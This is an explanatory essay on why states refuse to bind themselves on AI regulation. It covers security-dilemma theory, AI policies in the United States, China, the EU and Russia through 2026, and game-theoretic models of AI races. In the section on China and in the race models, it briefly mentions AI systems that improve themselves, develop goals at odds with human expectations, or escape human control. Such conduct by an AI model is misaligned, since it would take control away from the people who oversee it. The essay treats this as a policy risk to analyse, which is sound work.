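# Why states refuse to bind themselves on AI while their rivals stay free, and how such dilemmas have been escaped

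## What a security dilemma is

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, so they respond and all may end up worse off. The idea comes from the study of international relations. Two scholars arrived at it, both around 1950, and others have since used it to explain arms races and wars that neither side seems to have wanted. In the case of artificial intelligence (AI), a government that restricts its own developers, or its army's use of AI, may fall behind a rival that does neither. The rival can reason the same way, so both may go without limits they would have preferred to have.

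### No common enforcer

Security dilemmas arise because no authority above states can make them keep their promises. Scholars call this condition anarchy, though they don't mean chaos. Inside a country, as Jervis pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), a person who fears burglars can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone else. A state that fears attack has few ways to protect itself that are as harmless to others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also raid another country's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies, whatever the British government intended.

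Intentions also change. A government that is content today may give way to one that isn't, and no leader can bind a successor. So planners look at what a rival could do. *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler, 2008) traces the uncertainty to two sources: officials can never fully get into the minds of their counterparts abroad, and weapons are ambiguous. The book's example of an ambiguous weapon is American missile defence, which the George W. Bush administration presented as a shield against a limited attack by a country such as Iran or North Korea. Critics replied that a shield would also be useful to an attacker, because the United States could strike first and rely on its defences to stop whatever missiles survived.

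### Butterfield and Herz

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), he described groups that live side by side with no higher authority. Each worries about attack and gathers power to escape the power of the others. This makes the others less secure and compels them to "prepare for the worst", which gives the first group more reason to worry. The cycle can arise even if no group is malicious or mistaken.

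In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, the historian Herbert Butterfield (1950) approached the security dilemma by asking how a war looks after passions have cooled. People in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins. Long afterwards, he argued, the historian often finds that the two parties were each half right, one too wilful and the other too proud, and that a "terrible predicament" had set them at cross-purposes.

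Herz and Butterfield disagreed about the root of the security dilemma. In Booth and Wheeler's reading, Herz traced it to the situation, where groups must "kill or perish", and Butterfield traced it to a failure of imagination, in which people who know their own intentions are harmless cannot believe that anyone honestly fears them. According to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, an article on Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders would ever overcome this. If Butterfield was right, explaining the theory to governments achieves very little. Herz thought that superpowers that understood the dilemma might soften it.

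Jervis illustrates the failure Butterfield described with the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson testified that the treaty threatened only aggressors. Senator Tom Connally compared it to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars, and Acheson agreed. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence of aggressive intent. Jervis adds that leaders who think this way see expense as the only drawback of arming, so they arm more than they need to.

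### Two variables, four worlds

Given all this, Jervis asked, "why are we not all dead?" Part of his answer is that the dilemma's strength varies and depends heavily on two properties of the available weapons.

The offence-defence balance is whether a given effort achieves more in attack or in defence. Jervis splits it into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival puts into forces that could attack. If less, an arms race tends to die down, because each side can restore its safety with a smaller addition than the one that alarmed it, and the other side's reply is smaller still. The second is whether, with the forces already in place, it is better to strike first or to wait. Where striking first is better, a crisis can become a war that both sides hoped to avoid. Geography matters as well as technology. Oceans and mountains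 favour the defender. Russia's choice of a railway gauge broader than its neighbours' did too, because it made supply harder for any army invading Russia and for any Russian army invading its neighbours.

Distinguishability is whether an observer can tell a defensive activity from an offensive one or, where an agreement exists, a permitted activity from a forbidden one. For example, a line of forts with fixed guns can stop an invading army but cannot advance into another country. When forces differ this clearly, peaceful states can recognise one another by what they buy. They also get warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive weapons, and they can agree to ban weapons that mainly serve attack. Jervis rated distinguishability above defensive advantage, which eases the dilemma, because a clear difference between defensive and offensive forces comes close to abolishing it.

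Many diplomats have denied that offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish delegate at the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought the difference depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Some cases support him. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit aircraft that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without their cover. Hitler built forts in the west, and his foreign minister expected them to keep France from interfering in Central Europe. The British foreign secretary, John Simon, answered that some cases are clear even if the line between the two categories is blurred. Most of the governments at those talks agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially valuable to an attacker.

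Putting the two variables together gives Jervis's four worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors. Example: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it. | A milder dilemma: states can be safe together if they don't ask for too much. Example: single-warhead missiles in hardened silos. |
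| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No dilemma, but conquest remains possible. Example: missile submarines that an enemy can find and sink. | Doubly stable. Example: missile submarines that an enemy cannot find. |

In the nuclear examples, a missile in a silo can destroy a city in retaliation or hit another silo in a first strike, so a rival can't tell which its owner intends. But if each missile carries one warhead, and it takes more than one to destroy a silo, the side that shoots first uses up its missiles faster than it destroys the enemy's. In 1978, submarine missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they are no use for hunting other submarines. That requires separate anti-submarine forces, which a state could choose not to build if it wanted to reassure its rival. The two lower boxes therefore differ only in whether anti-submarine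 forces are effective.

In 1914, European leaders expected a short war that the attacker would win, and that belief put them in the most dangerous of the four worlds. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong within months. Jervis thinks that if they had understood the technology they already had, they would have been living in the safest of the four. This fits awkwardly with a remark elsewhere in the same article that for most of the period between 1871 and 1914 nobody could have separated offensive from defensive forces in Europe, but the remark doesn't undermine the point about the strength of the defence.

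### Where AI belongs

Civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart. The same data centre can train a model for a hospital and a model for an air force, and sometimes one model can serve both. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give examples in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Software that plans supply chains can coordinate a swarm of drones. A self-steering cargo ship could carry missiles, with no crew quarters to mark it as a warship. A model for discovering drugs could help someone design a pathogen. Converting civilian AI to military use is also fast, since it mostly involves software and data. Nuclear technology, by contrast, sits in its own facilities, and a visitor to a power reactor learns little about the rest of a country's forces.

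Vaynman and Volpe distinguish civilian from military uses, whereas Jervis distinguished defence from offence. AI blurs both distinctions. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them or help an intruder break in. Even an observer who knew that a model belonged to an army would not know whether the army wanted it for defence or offence.

Vaynman and Volpe don't think military AI must remain hard to tell apart from civilian AI. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened silos in remote places and left the space rockets above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. Governments could likewise run military AI on separate hardware and isolated networks. But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because the two governments moved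 their missiles underground to help them survive an attack. It is harder to see what an army would gain by cutting itself off from commercial computing, beyond the general interest in clear boundaries that Vaynman and Volpe think the leading powers share.

There is no agreement on how AI will affect the offence-defence balance. According to the editors of the same volume, James Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work) would not let one nuclear power disarm another. The defender can use decoys, randomise its behaviour and keep systems off networks, and the attacker can never test the plan in advance. The threat of retaliation would therefore continue to protect nuclear powers from one another, much as it has for decades. But Fearon also expects AI to put biological and chemical weapons within reach of small groups, which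 would seem to favour attackers. Miles Brundage foresees much lower barriers to cyberwarfare, and warns that a state which thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first. Sarah Kreps sees the danger in the long period when states don't know what their rivals have, so a faster and more open race might even be safer. Karl Mueller argues that what leaders believe about the balance matters most, a view supported by the outbreak of war in 1914, when many leaders wrongly thought that attackers had the advantage.

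So AI belongs in the upper row of the table for now, and its column probably differs from one use to another.

### From weapons to rules

In the classic security dilemma, a state builds something and its neighbour feels threatened. A dilemma over rules can arise without anyone building anything, because each state fears that its rival will not limit itself and protects itself by refusing limits too. Suppose two governments would each accept a cap on some kind of AI training if the other did. The first delays legislation until it sees what the second will do. The second cannot tell whether the first is being cautious or ambitious, so it delays too. The first then takes that delay as evidence that its rival will not limit itself. Neither government has bound itself, which would mean accepting a rule it could not drop without legal, political or material harm. The prospect of that harm would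 make its promise more credible to its rival, but it also makes each government afraid to go first.

States making this kind of calculation can overlook mutual restraint. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. Britain would gain if only it built, be much worse off if only Russia built, and spend a good deal of money to stay where it was if both built. The memorandum therefore favoured building, but it left out the case in which neither country built.

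Americans argued more carefully about whether to start a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to stay safe even if the Soviets led in the new weapon, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain. Both sides had at least considered what would happen if the United States held back while a rival went ahead, and a government deciding whether to limit its AI must do the same.

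States may also be reluctant to regulate AI for economic reasons. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, described most states as more wary of overregulating AI than of underregulating it, for fear of driving innovation elsewhere. No major jurisdiction had banned research into general AI, either because the threat did not seem immediate or because the work would move to another country. A small country that worries about losing its start-ups would have this economic problem even if every other country were a trusted ally. The problem becomes a security dilemma when the government thinks the capability will end up with someone who could use it against the country.

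### Fear, temptation and conquest

Three models from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguish the reasons a state might refuse to bind itself.

In a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and racing if the other races. The name comes from a story of Rousseau's about hunters surrounding a stag. If they all hold their posts, they will all eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. The only obstacle to cooperation is the fear that another hunter will leave, and that fear can be enough to prevent it. If a hunter says he doubts his neighbour, the neighbour has a reason to doubt him too, and both then have more reason to chase the rabbit.

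A prisoner's dilemma adds temptation, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Reassurance alone won't prevent a race, since a state certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by racing. Mutual restraint becomes more likely when the two sides expect to face the same choice repeatedly.

In deadlock, at least one side prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint, so no assurance can produce a deal. (Jervis uses the word for something else, the outcome in which both sides have defected.)

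A state that wants conquest puts its neighbours in something close to deadlock. In Booth and Wheeler's terms, a government that has concluded that another is a definite threat faces a "strategic challenge" and no longer a security dilemma. Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor* that the standard prescription for a greedy state is to deter it with military strength and evident resolve and to weaken it by economic and political means. Treating a state that is merely afraid in the same way makes it more afraid.

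Governments have probably misjudged rivals in both directions. Britain in the 1930s took Hitler for a man with limited grievances and tried to meet them, partly because of what its leaders believed about the origins of the First World War. Jervis says the policy was well designed for a Germany content with its place, but that it "helped destroy Europe". France in the 1920s kept a larger army than Britain and moved quickly against any German assertiveness, which may have made Germany more hostile than it had to be.

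Many states are both afraid and ambitious, which makes it harder to tell which motive is driving them. Historians have long asked whether Germany went to war in 1914 to become a world power or to protect a weakening ally and its own position. Jervis thinks the question is partly misleading, because leaders who believed that attack was the best defence expected one war to achieve both aims. A government may likewise refuse limits on AI both because it hopes to lead and because it fears coming second, and its rival would see the same refusal whichever motive was stronger.

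## Which states have bound themselves, and how the others explain their refusal

Most binding rules on AI apply to companies. Governments have written far fewer rules for their own armed forces, and have accepted almost no obligations to one another. A country can therefore regulate AI strictly at home and still give its rivals no assurance. When a leader calls a rival unregulated, that may be true of the rival's army even if its companies are regulated.

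### Three layers of binding

Domestic laws set what developers must test, disclose or keep out of their products. A government usually needs a legislature's approval to repeal one, but executive orders and agency rules are much easier to undo. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the Commerce Department rescinded another Biden-era measure, the AI Diffusion Rule on exports of advanced chips, two days before it was due to take effect.

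Rules that a state sets for its own armed forces bind it even less. The ministry that writes them can usually waive or rewrite them, and outsiders may never find out. The laws of war apply to weapons that use AI as they do to any others, but they do not limit how capable the AI may be.

A state has an obligation to a rival only if it has made an international commitment. That commitment may be a treaty, which has serious consequences if broken, or an understanding between two leaders, which either can drop with few consequences. The table shows where four powers stood in late 2026.

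| | Law on companies | Rules for its own armed forces | International commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | No comprehensive federal law; voluntary testing of the most advanced models; binding laws in some states | 2023 directive on autonomous weapons; 2026 strategy that puts speed first | Signed the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024), which exempts national defence; informal understandings with China |
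| **China** | Binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI services and labelling | No public directive like the American one; position papers favour human control | Informal understandings with the United States |
| **European Union** | AI Act, with powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Outside the AI Act; left to member states | Signed the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) |
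| **Russia** | National strategy, voluntary ethics code and special regimes for testing AI | 2022 defence ministry concept on weapons with AI | Opposes a new treaty on autonomous weapons |

### The United States

Three days after taking office in January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told agencies to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he objected to foreign governments pressuring American technology companies.

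The administration's allies in Congress then tried to stop the states from regulating. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws aimed at AI. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in the race with China. State attorneys general from both parties objected, as did many Republican governors, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

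Later that month the White House published its AI action plan, *Winning the Race*, which described a race for global dominance and proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* (Mills, 2026) reports that California, Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois pressed ahead anyway. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Such laws bind the companies that matter most to the race, since most of them are based in California.

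The main American rule for the armed forces is a Defense Department directive, last revised in January 2023. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the need is urgent. But in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that aims to give the military the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He judged moving too slowly to be a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend.

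The government has not left AI companies entirely alone. Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme for evaluating the most advanced models and giving the government early access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. And in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, one of the leading developers, to treat its newest models as subject to export controls. Dodge and Hochberg report that Anthropic responded by withdrawing two models, Mythos and Fable, from public release. (By their own footnote, the model Claude largely wrote this part of their article.)

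Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 are harder to reduce to one position. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. When reporters asked Trump about this the next day, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He acknowledged a need for some regulation but named no rule. He said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

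Later in September Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Hours later at the White House, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, a contrast Roytburg (2026) draws in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

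In November Trump sounded more open to guardrails. He told CBS that he didn't mind them as long as they did not leave his country in "a deep second position" to China, which he claimed had nothing comparable. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) says it remained unclear what level of safeguards he had in mind. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful managing, but that he opposed regulation that would stifle it. News outlets disagree about which kind of regulation he meant. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which would leave room for American law. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports the word as "robust", which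 would leave much less. A day later Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails".

### China

China does restrict what companies do with AI, contrary to Trump's claim that it has no such restrictions. It has regulated recommendation algorithms since 2022 and synthetic images, audio and video since January 2023. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023, and since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content. Under the Interim Measures, a company that wants to offer the public a chatbot capable of shaping opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. It must also exclude material that the state forbids, such as calls to overthrow the political system. No American federal law sets comparable requirements for offering a chatbot to the public.

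But the Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They do not cap training or limit what the army may do with a model, and much of their purpose is to control information. The rules undercut the argument that only American companies face a regulatory burden, but they do little to reassure an American planner who worries about a Chinese lead in cyberattack.

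China has moved more slowly on a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of its 2025 plan. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026). Standards that applied to development could cover some of what the Interim Measures leave out.

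Later that month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, carried an essay on the risk of losing control of AI. It warned that if AI systems rapidly improved themselves in an "intelligence explosion", they could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the China specialist Matt Sheehan's view that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on the subject. However, the essay does not call for slowing down, and some may read it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change in policy. Meanwhile Zhipu, one of China's leading developers, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", a step towards the process *Qiushi* warned about.

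China has published many principles on military AI but very few procedures. In a 2021 position paper, it urged all countries to keep weapons under human control and to be prudent about using AI in war, but it has released nothing that shows who in its own forces must approve an autonomous weapon.

### The European Union and Russia

The European Union has gone furthest in binding companies, without waiting for other states to act. Its AI Act of 2024 sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The heaviest duties fall on providers of the most capable models, which the act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These providers must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers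 up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or operates it. The act justifies this exclusion on the grounds that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that international law is a better framework for AI in war. The exclusion makes the act a poor example of unilateral disarmament. Europe also gives up less by regulating the leading developers than the United States would, because most of those the act covers are American.

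Even so, in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The rules would take effect by December 2027 at the latest instead of in August 2026. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date would move from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission argued that the technical standards weren't ready, and it presented the delay as part of a wider effort to cut red tape and make European companies more competitive. Duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

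Russia's main AI policies promote the technology. It adopted a national strategy in 2019 and revised it in 2024. Since 2020, companies have been able to apply for special legal regimes that exempt them from some existing rules while they test products. In disarmament talks, Russian diplomats have argued that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that no new treaty is needed.

### What a refusal can mean

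When a government turns down limits and points to its rival, there are at least three ways to read it.

A state may fear that rivals will exploit its restraint. In May 2025, Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* asked Vance whether the United States could pause AI development if it became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then be enslaved to Chinese AI. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes that dropping rules makes a country safer, but a government can act on this fear even if it is mistaken.

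A state may also prefer to race, which is the deadlock described earlier. A government that expects to win and thinks the prize is worth the danger does not want a limit, even one that would apply to both sides.

Officials may also cite a rival as a pretext. They may oppose rules because they want investment, because companies have lobbied them or because they dislike regulation in general, and then point to China because national security persuades people whom those reasons would not.

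One way to distinguish these motives is to ask whether the government would accept a limit if it could verify that its rival kept the same one. A government that feared exploitation would accept, because verification would remove that fear. A government that wanted to race would refuse, and so would one that had used its rival as a pretext for protecting an industry, although it would need a new argument. Rules that have little to do with the rivalry can help separate the last two. A government protecting an industry has a reason to block a law on AI in hiring, while one bent on winning has no particular reason to do so.

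Agreeing to a verifiable limit would not prove that a state's intentions were harmless. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would cheat if it could, yet both would sign a deal that made cheating impossible. A state that is behind may also favour limits because they slow the leader. Where limits cannot be verified, a refusal does not show whether a government is frightened or ambitious, since both kinds will refuse.

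### What the record shows so far

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered the other a limit on AI with inspections attached, so the evidence is indirect.

Trump's November interview comes closest to expressing fear, because he tied his objection to what China was doing. But he did not say he would accept a rule if China accepted it too. He said rules must not leave his country far behind, which a leader who only wanted to stay ahead could also say. A preference for racing better explains his September statements. He put the American lead at about a year, by Mills's account, and wanted to keep it. He asked nothing of China, and even cited its supposed agreement as support for leaving AI alone.

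His officials have behaved differently. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg takes this as an early sign that the administration's diplomacy and its public posture don't fully match. In November Bessent reported an understanding on human involvement in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. These steps suggest that part of the government sees a shared danger, but they don't pass the test, because a notification channel doesn't limit either country's AI and the understanding has no known means of verification.

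The moratorium is the best evidence that competition with China is a pretext. It would have frozen state laws on matters such as automated hiring, where it is hard to see how a rule could hand China the lead. Its supporters answered that complying with fifty different laws takes developers time and money whatever the laws are about. The administration also narrowed its aims somewhat. In his December order, Trump asked for a federal law to override state rules but told his advisers that the proposal should not override child-safety laws.

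The government may be protecting AI companies, but several of their leaders seem not to want the protection. Amodei and Altman asked the UN Security Council in September for shared international rules, and Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a statement in which about 1,337 employees of the leading Western companies asked the US government to help pace AI progress. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, did not join the other executives. A company may have selfish reasons to ask for rules as well as to oppose them. Roytburg observes that only a few rich companies could easily meet the extensive testing that Amodei and Altman favour.

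The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic also counts against the idea that the government is simply protecting its AI companies, since a government that put them first would hardly have pushed one into withdrawing its newest models. In November, Business Standard reports, Washington moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips. The administration has been willing to make American companies give up sales and releases to keep a capability from others. This willingness fits fear and the wish to win about equally well, and suggests that any pretext is only part of the explanation.

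Some American opponents of limits would refuse even a reciprocal deal. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign an agreement and break it, while American courts would make American companies obey. They consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing campaign, with nothing for an inspector to see. Both objections express fear of exploitation, and reliable verification would answer them. But they also hold that the two countries want fundamentally different world orders and that this conflict produces the race. If that is right, verification would not be enough, because the United States would still want AI as a means of prevailing, which is close to deadlock. Dodge and Hochberg are not describing the administration's thinking, and they complain that the 2025 action plan mentions China only twice and lacks a geopolitical perspective.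 Their count understates the plan's attention to the rivalry, since one of its headings calls for countering Chinese influence in international bodies, but the plan does emphasize industry.

China talks more readily about limits. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen, Xi again called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could harm innovation. China has also founded a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries had joined at its launch in July 2026, none of them a major Western democracy. Dodge and Hochberg dismiss such efforts as a way for the country in second place to slow the one in first. The suspicion is reasonable, but a sincerely worried state would make the same speeches, so the speeches don't show whether China is sincere.

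A Chinese offer to accept inspection would be better evidence, but even Chinese advocates of cooperation do not expect one soon. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls for the two countries to share information about AI accidents and discuss safety testing. But Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University, writes that nuclear and other strategic forces are too sensitive for much mutual transparency in the near term, and he advises against rushing into substantive military talks. He also thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. His colleague Xiao Qian says Washington's talk of winning a race makes cooperation politically difficult, though American officials could reply that China's secrecy also makes it difficult.

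The test matters less for Europe, because it accepted rules for companies without asking its rivals to match them. Its proposal to delay them has more to do with commercial competition than military competition, and nobody knows whether the Commission would have kept the original dates if American companies had faced similar rules at home.

Russia shows the clearest signs that it would refuse limits even if its rivals accepted them. It has opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons for years, although it trails the United States and China in AI and Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. If states that are behind favour limits to slow the leaders, Russia should be among the keenest supporters of such a treaty. Since 2022 it has also been fighting a war in Ukraine in which both armies are racing to make their drones more autonomous.

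## When restraint is the losing choice

Governments that refuse limits on AI usually argue that holding back would leave them worse off if a rival raced. That is often true, but it doesn't settle what they should do if the rival might hold back too. Game theorists study this choice by assigning numbers to the possible outcomes. Nobody can measure those numbers, but writing them down shows which beliefs the case for racing depends on.

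The table shows the payoffs in the three games described earlier. Each cell gives the payoff to the state choosing the row, then the payoff to its rival. The numbers only rank the outcomes, from 3 (best) to 0 (worst).

| Game | The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Hold back | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| | Race | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stag hunt | Hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
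| | Race | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Deadlock | Hold back | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| | Race | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is each state's dominant choice, meaning it is better whatever the rival does. Both states therefore race and get a payoff of 1 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 2. In the stag hunt, mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual racing is also a Nash equilibrium, so two frightened states can get stuck there.

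In all three games, a state that is sure its rival will race does better by racing too. If the rival holds back, racing is still the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the stag hunt. Which of these describes AI depends mostly on how much danger a state brings on itself by racing.

### A race that nobody can leave

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presented the first formal model of an AI race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of precaution, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precaution level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's precaution level is the probability that its AI is safe, so a team that wins with a level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

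In the model, a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, so at full enmity losing is as bad as a disaster. Suppose two teams are at full enmity and their capabilities can differ by up to 2 points. If neither knows even its own capability, both take full precautions. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is about 33%, because weaker teams take fewer precautions. If each knows both, the chance is about 42%, because a leader who can see a rival close behind also takes fewer precautions. Halving the enmity lowers that risk to 23%. Adding teams also raises the risk. When no team knows anyone's capability, the risk is zero with two teams but 60% with five.

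The model explains how rivals who would all prefer safe AI can end up building dangerous AI. It doesn't explain why they race, because teams in the model can't drop out.

### Whether to accelerate

In later models, a state can choose whether to race. One example is *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety, and one of them is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first to develop it gets A, and the second gets a smaller amount, B, from using what the first has built. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as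 losing control of AI or a war between great powers.

Accelerating against a country that keeps to the baseline pace is worthwhile when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by improving its odds of coming first. Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second 4, and a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a 30% chance of winning. Mutual caution is worth 7 to each country, since each has an even chance of winning. Accelerating alone raises that chance to 70% and is worth 8.2 minus the shared cost. If that cost is below 1.2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 1.2, they are in a stag hunt, which RAND's researchers call a coordination game.

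But a country whose rival is already accelerating should always accelerate too, however large the shared danger. This follows from the assumption that one reckless country creates all of the danger and a second adds none. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that later work might change. They also note that a country in second place may benefit from the leader's efforts, and if it benefits enough, it has no reason to hurry. The next section considers how much a lead is worth, which is partly a factual question.

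Countries can revisit this choice, so the RAND researchers also let them choose again in each of many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does both countries earn something from the AI they have. If each fixes its pace at the outset, patience helps only if a country earns more per round by being cautious than by accelerating alone. How much more depends on how near AGI is. Suppose accelerating would bring a net gain of 0.9 if AGI arrived in the current round. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a cautious country has to earn only 0.1 more per round to outweigh that gain. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 0.9 more. Even when AGI is far off, this requirement may be hard to meet, since faster development will often bring in more money and military power before AGI arrives.

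Threats can make cooperation easier. Each country might keep to the baseline but threaten to accelerate for good if the other does. Cheating would then replace many rounds of mutual caution with many rounds of mutual racing. If AGI is far enough away, cooperation can last as long as mutual caution earns more per round than mutual racing. But each country must be able to see the other accelerate, and the threat weakens as AGI approaches, because a country that cheats may win before the other can respond.

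Repeating the game doesn't guarantee cooperation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a second RAND paper, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. It finds that repeated play, the prospect of superweapons, and the option of a preemptive strike all intensify the competition. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential and other shared risks that build up over time.

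### How likely disaster has to be

A simpler calculation shows how the same two countries can move from one game to another as the danger rises. Let W be the value of winning the race with AI under control, D the much worse value of doom, and p the probability that whoever builds the AI loses control of it. If nobody builds, both get 0. A country that builds alone gets W with probability 1 − p and D with probability p, so it does better to hold back when

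p > W / (W + |D|).

Above that threshold, the game is a stag hunt. The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and coming second to a safe rival is no worse than the present. With those preferences fixed, the game two countries face depends on how likely they think doom is. Below about 5%, both prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, because each has an even chance of winning and the risk of doom is small. This is deadlock. Between about 5% and 10%, both would prefer mutual restraint, but each would still race if the other held back, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. Above 10% it is a stag hunt, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to do the same.

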